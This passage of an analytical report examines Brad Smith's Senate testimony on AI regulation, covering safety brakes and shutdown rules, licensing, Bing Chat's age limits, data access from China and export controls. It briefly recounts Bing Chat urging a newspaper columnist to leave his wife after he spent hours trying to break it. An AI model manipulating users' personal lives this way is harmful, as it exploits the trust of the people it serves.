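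The reported version is broader than the written proposal of 2023, which began with highly capable systems in critical infrastructure. A rule for autonomous devices could cover a specialized grid controller that the earlier wording might have missed, but it could also cover a delivery drone or warehouse robot that posed no threat to a large network. The reported version also lacks the short list of conditions that kept the 2023 proposal manageable, and a brake suited to a power plant would make little sense on a small robot.

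Smith also wanted a legal duty to report incidents and to tell victims when a rogue AI agent had broken into their systems. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework already included incident reporting, but Smith's four steps did not. Reports would make safety brakes more useful, because a utility could learn from a brake failure elsewhere. Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had started to disclose undesired behavior by their agents. A legal duty would also apply to companies that preferred not to disclose such behavior.

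Smith called it the biggest and most important measure to have government evaluators approve frontier models before release. This resembles the license he requested in 2023 but differs greatly from his position in May 2025, when he warned against "pre-approval requirements."

He wanted Britain to lead because he considered its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. According to Geo News, the institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, so Britain would also have to change its own system to meet Smith's standard. Testing a model before release would not replace the tests he had wanted from deployers, because it might not show whether a utility, for example, could safely switch the model off.

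Smith told the BBC that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI". This was an exaggeration in the European Union, which had adopted its AI Act in 2024. Under the act's article on human oversight, people supervising a high-risk AI system should be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The high-risk category includes AI safety components used in supplying electricity and water, although the act set later starting dates for these rules.

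Montana came close to requiring a brake. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally applied to any critical infrastructure facility that AI controlled in whole or in part. The deployer would have had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Before a full shutdown, the deployer would have had to consider the disruption it might cause. The deployer would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review that plan every year. In this respect the bill was better than Smith's scheme, because it dealt directly with the danger of switching off a system that people depend on.

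Lawmakers deleted all of these requirements before passing the bill. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* described the change as softening a shutdown requirement into a risk management policy. The governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which still lists it under a title that mentions shutdowns.

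The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognized standard. A plan prepared under federal requirements is also enough. The requirement covers only AI that makes, or substantially contributes to, a "consequential decision". The act does not define that term, so a system that adjusts power plants may or may not qualify. Even if it did, the deployer could write the policy after putting the system into operation, and the act does not expressly require a way to switch the system off.

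## Senators' questions about OpenAI, Bing Chat and China

Senators also questioned Smith about Microsoft's own business. They spent much more time on its chatbot and its work in China than on OpenAI, although Smith's main example of a highly capable model was OpenAI's GPT-4.

### OpenAI and the holder of the license

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, no senator asked about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its terms or Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Ossoff came closest when he tried to find out which company would need a license. After the hearing, Hawley sent Smith seven written questions for the record, none of which concerned OpenAI.

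He asked Smith whether Microsoft would need a license to use a GPT model in a product such as Office, or whether GPT would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was "more the latter".

Under that answer, OpenAI would need the license for a new model, and Microsoft could then add the model to Office without applying again. Microsoft would still need its data center license to host the model. Smith wanted the rest of the industry to accept new rules too, and explained why in POLITICO Tech's *What Microsoft’s Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI*, an interview released on the day of Schumer's forum.

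Some Microsoft products built on OpenAI's models might need their own license if they counted as highest-risk applications. Smith explained in the Blueprint that the company dealing directly with a customer would have the duty to know that customer. That company would probably be OpenAI for a ChatGPT subscriber and Microsoft for a business that bought access to GPT-4 through Azure.

Smith did not say what should happen if the host changed the model. A company can train a model further on its own data or connect it to new tools, and either change may give the model abilities that the original tests did not cover. If only OpenAI held the license, it would be unclear who had to test Microsoft's version. The law would need to require a new review after any substantial change, whichever company made it.

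A regulator would also need to know who had the final say over a release. If Microsoft could block or approve a model through the joint safety board that Smith described in 2025, it would be reasonable to hold Microsoft responsible for the decision too. In 2023, the senators could have asked about Microsoft's influence over releases.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI has changed since 2023, when Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). Under terms announced on April 27, 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, receives a capped share of its revenue through 2030 and has a nonexclusive license to its models and products through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud provider, so under Smith's plan every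 provider that ran OpenAI's most capable models would need a data center license.

### Bing Chat and children

Hawley asked mainly whether Bing Chat was safe for children. Smith could not remember the minimum age, but accepted 13 when Hawley suggested it. He said Microsoft had age verification systems that typically involved a parent's permission. Hawley doubted that Microsoft could enforce the limit, because a child can enter any age.

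Smith described two safeguards against harmful conversations. A program called a classifier picks out dangerous requests, such as a question about how to blow up a school. "Metaprompts", instructions that guide the model's behavior, then keep the chatbot from answering. If someone asked how to commit suicide, the chatbot would typically encourage them to seek counseling and tell them how to find it.

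In the second round of questions, Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to a higher age limit and a reliable way to verify ages. Smith said his colleagues would not want him to make news without talking to them first, but he was willing to discuss the right age. He did not think 13 was necessarily too young. South Korea's education minister had told him about plans for digital textbooks with AI tutors for math, coding and English, and Smith thought an eighth grader should be able to get that kind of help with algebra.

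Hawley replied that he was asking about Bing Chat, not tutors. The distinction was fair because a school can limit a tutor to one subject and supervise its use. Smith's example supports giving 13-year-olds some access to AI, but it is weak evidence that they should have a chatbot that will discuss almost anything.

Hawley cited a February 2023 conversation in which Bing Chat urged a New York Times technology columnist to leave his wife. Smith said that only 20,000 people had access to the system then, and that the columnist had spent two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day trying to break it. He said that Microsoft had not envisioned that use but fixed the problem the next day, and that the same attempt would no longer work.

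Microsoft's small initial release and quick fix both count in its favor. But a fix protects only later users, and the company has to learn of the failure first. It is less likely to hear about a disturbing conversation from a 13-year-old, who may not tell anyone, than from a columnist, who will publish it.

Smith argued that technology needs real users and that Microsoft, unlike the social media companies, was fixing problems in "hours and days". Hawley objected that this meant learning from failures, and he did not want any child to be a "guinea pig". He said Microsoft could learn from its own scientists' failures instead. Smith agreed that nobody of any age should be a guinea pig.

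Hawley then asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children. Smith said he was not asking for trust, though he hoped the company would earn it, and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley answered that there was no such obligation. Smith explained that he meant the one in the senators' framework, but Hawley wanted Microsoft to promise that day to keep everyone under 18 off its chatbots, which Smith would not do.

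Hawley was right that a proposed law could not protect children already using the product. It is also unclear how much Smith's proposed license would have helped. He later told Ossoff that it would mainly cover the model, so an official could have approved GPT-4 without examining how Bing Chat behaved in a two-hour conversation. He also said the law should deal with high-risk applications, including those that make decisions affecting children's rights or needs. Bing Chat might have needed separate approval under that rule, but only if the law treated a conversation as a decision.

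#### The written answers on age

Microsoft's rule for children under 13 was stricter than Smith's spoken answer suggested. Microsoft said in its written answers that a parent could consent to a Microsoft account for a child under 13, but the account would not give access to the full Bing chat. Microsoft also barred these accounts from Copilot, its new AI feature for Windows.

In its written answer, Microsoft said it had an "age gate" before anyone could create an account, and called its approach the industry's best practice. It did not explain how the gate would detect a false age. The only stronger check it described was an Xbox trial, begun in August 2023, in which adult volunteers matched a selfie to a government identity document. Microsoft said such checks needed more research because they require sensitive personal information. That is a real drawback, but Microsoft did not refute Hawley's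 suspicion that a 12-year-old could simply claim to be 13.

Hawley also asked in writing why Microsoft had chosen 13 rather than 18 as the minimum age. Microsoft answered that it had weighed the risks before launch and found that AI could help young people learn and prepare for work. It noted that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gave it special obligations toward children under 13. This federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting these children's personal information.

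A company would set a minimum age of 13 because of COPPA, but complying with a privacy law does not show that a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old. Microsoft said in another answer that more research was needed on how younger users interact with generative AI and how it affects them. This supports Hawley's complaint, since teenagers were already using the product while those questions remained open.

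### Access to chat data from China

Hawley also asked where children's conversations went. Smith said that Microsoft followed COPPA, kept American users' data in the United States, and let people see, correct or delete the information it held about them. Hawley pointed out that people abroad can sometimes read data stored in America, as had happened at other technology companies. He asked whether a Microsoft engineer in China could read what an American child had typed into Bing Chat. Smith said, "I don't believe so," and promised to check.

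In a broader written question, Hawley asked whether employees in China had ever accessed American citizens' personal data and, if not, what security measures prevented it. Microsoft replied that its global engineering teams sometimes had to enter systems that stored customers' data to improve products or fix problems. It said engineers outside the United States had no standing access to Bing Chat data linked to people's names. When a task required it, they could get access to chat data that did not include account registration details, such as the user's name.

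Smith's spoken answer is compatible with the written one only if Microsoft kept its engineers in China from getting this access, which the written answer did not say. It also did not answer the question of whether anyone in China had ever seen Americans' personal data. The most natural reading is that an engineer in China could have been allowed to read some conversations, possibly including a child's.

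Removing the account details gives only limited protection, because the chat text would still include a child's name, school or street if the child mentioned them. Microsoft did not say whether it removed such details from the text before giving engineers access.

### Microsoft's business in China

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked Smith about false stories that spread after the 2023 wildfire on Maui. Smith said Microsoft believed China had directed a campaign, in several languages, to blame the fire on an American weather weapon. When Blackburn asked about China's influence campaigns, he suggested updating export controls and making more use of AI to detect such campaigns. He considered Russia's influence operations the most global and estimated that its government spent more than $1 billion a year on them.

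Hawley asked whether Microsoft was "too entwined with China". He cited Microsoft Research Asia, set up in Beijing in the late 1990s, and its center in Shanghai. He also alleged that Microsoft recruited its 10,000 employees in China from state-owned organizations and that they later went back. Smith confirmed the number of employees but said that, to his knowledge, they did not move back and forth in this way. He added that Microsoft limited what it did in China and did not, for example, work on quantum computing or provide facial recognition services there.

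Microsoft gave more detail about these limits in writing, saying that Microsoft Research Asia did not work with researchers or students from Chinese military institutes, or with academics at universities on two US government trade restriction lists. It also avoided collaborations in China on sensitive uses such as facial recognition and synthetic media. Microsoft said the center gave it access to world-class talent and made its research freely available. A Chinese military researcher could therefore still read what the center published, though the restrictions might keep Microsoft from training that researcher directly.

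#### The face database

In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb, a database that Hawley said contained 10 million faces collected without people's consent. He said it stayed online for three years and that China used it to train much of its facial recognition software. Smith said he was not familiar with that and offered to provide information. He argued that China led in facial recognition because it has 1.4 billion people and uses the technology in so many places, which gives it an enormous amount of data.

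Smith's explanation for China's lead is plausible, but it does not rule out that Chinese developers also used Microsoft's database. Hawley asked in writing how many times people in China had accessed it. Microsoft answered that it had retired the database in 2019 and had no data on where earlier visitors were. Retiring the database could not have removed copies that people already had. The hearing and the written answers therefore neither confirm nor refute Hawley's claim.

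#### Smith's case for staying

Hawley asked how much Microsoft had invested in AI development in China. Smith did not know, but said China accounted for only 1.5 percent of the company's global revenue. Hawley replied that Microsoft could then afford to leave. In its written answer, Microsoft gave no figure, saying it tracked AI spending by business unit, not by region.

Smith defended staying in China by pointing to the needs of foreign companies there. He asked Hawley to imagine General Motors selling cars in China and needing somewhere to keep its data. Smith thought the company's trade secrets would be safer in an American company's data center than in a Chinese company's. Hawley was not persuaded. He wanted General Motors to build its cars in the United States and did not want American companies to help the Chinese government in any way.

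Microsoft's answer to Hawley's last written question weakens this argument considerably. Microsoft disclosed that it had licensed some of its cloud technology for business customers to another company in China, which ran the local data centers and provided technical support. A customer like General Motors, which Smith had used as an example, would get Microsoft's technology, but an American company would not be running the data center. The operator's contract required it to follow Microsoft's policies on government requests for data, though a contract may not protect a company in China from pressure by its own government.

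In the same answer, Microsoft said it had rejected all 25 legal requests for data that Chinese law enforcement sent it in 2021 and 2022. This is a good record, but Microsoft did not say how many requests the local operator received, so the figure may leave out much of what Hawley wanted to know.

#### Export controls

Blumenthal asked whether Smith was satisfied that Microsoft could prevent the misuse of its technology in China. Smith said he felt good about the company's record but that it had to stay vigilant. He proposed a new kind of export control that would combine rules for chips, cloud services and AI models. If a country raised some concerns, the government might let NVIDIA sell chips only to a trusted, licensed data center there. The operator would have to know its customers, run the model securely and block certain uses.

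Blumenthal compared this to the controls that keep American companies from helping China or Russia with nuclear weapons. Dally thought the comparison failed because other companies also made AI chips. He said that if customers could not buy from NVIDIA, they would buy elsewhere, programmers would write software for the rival chips, and the United States could lose its lead.

Smith took Dally's concern seriously but did not want to excuse a harmful sale by saying that someone else would have made it. He said that protecting people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Yet his case for staying in China also relied on his expectation that Chinese companies would take over the data if Microsoft left. That argument is stronger than the excuse he rejected only if Microsoft's presence makes the data safer, and the local operator's role puts that in doubt.
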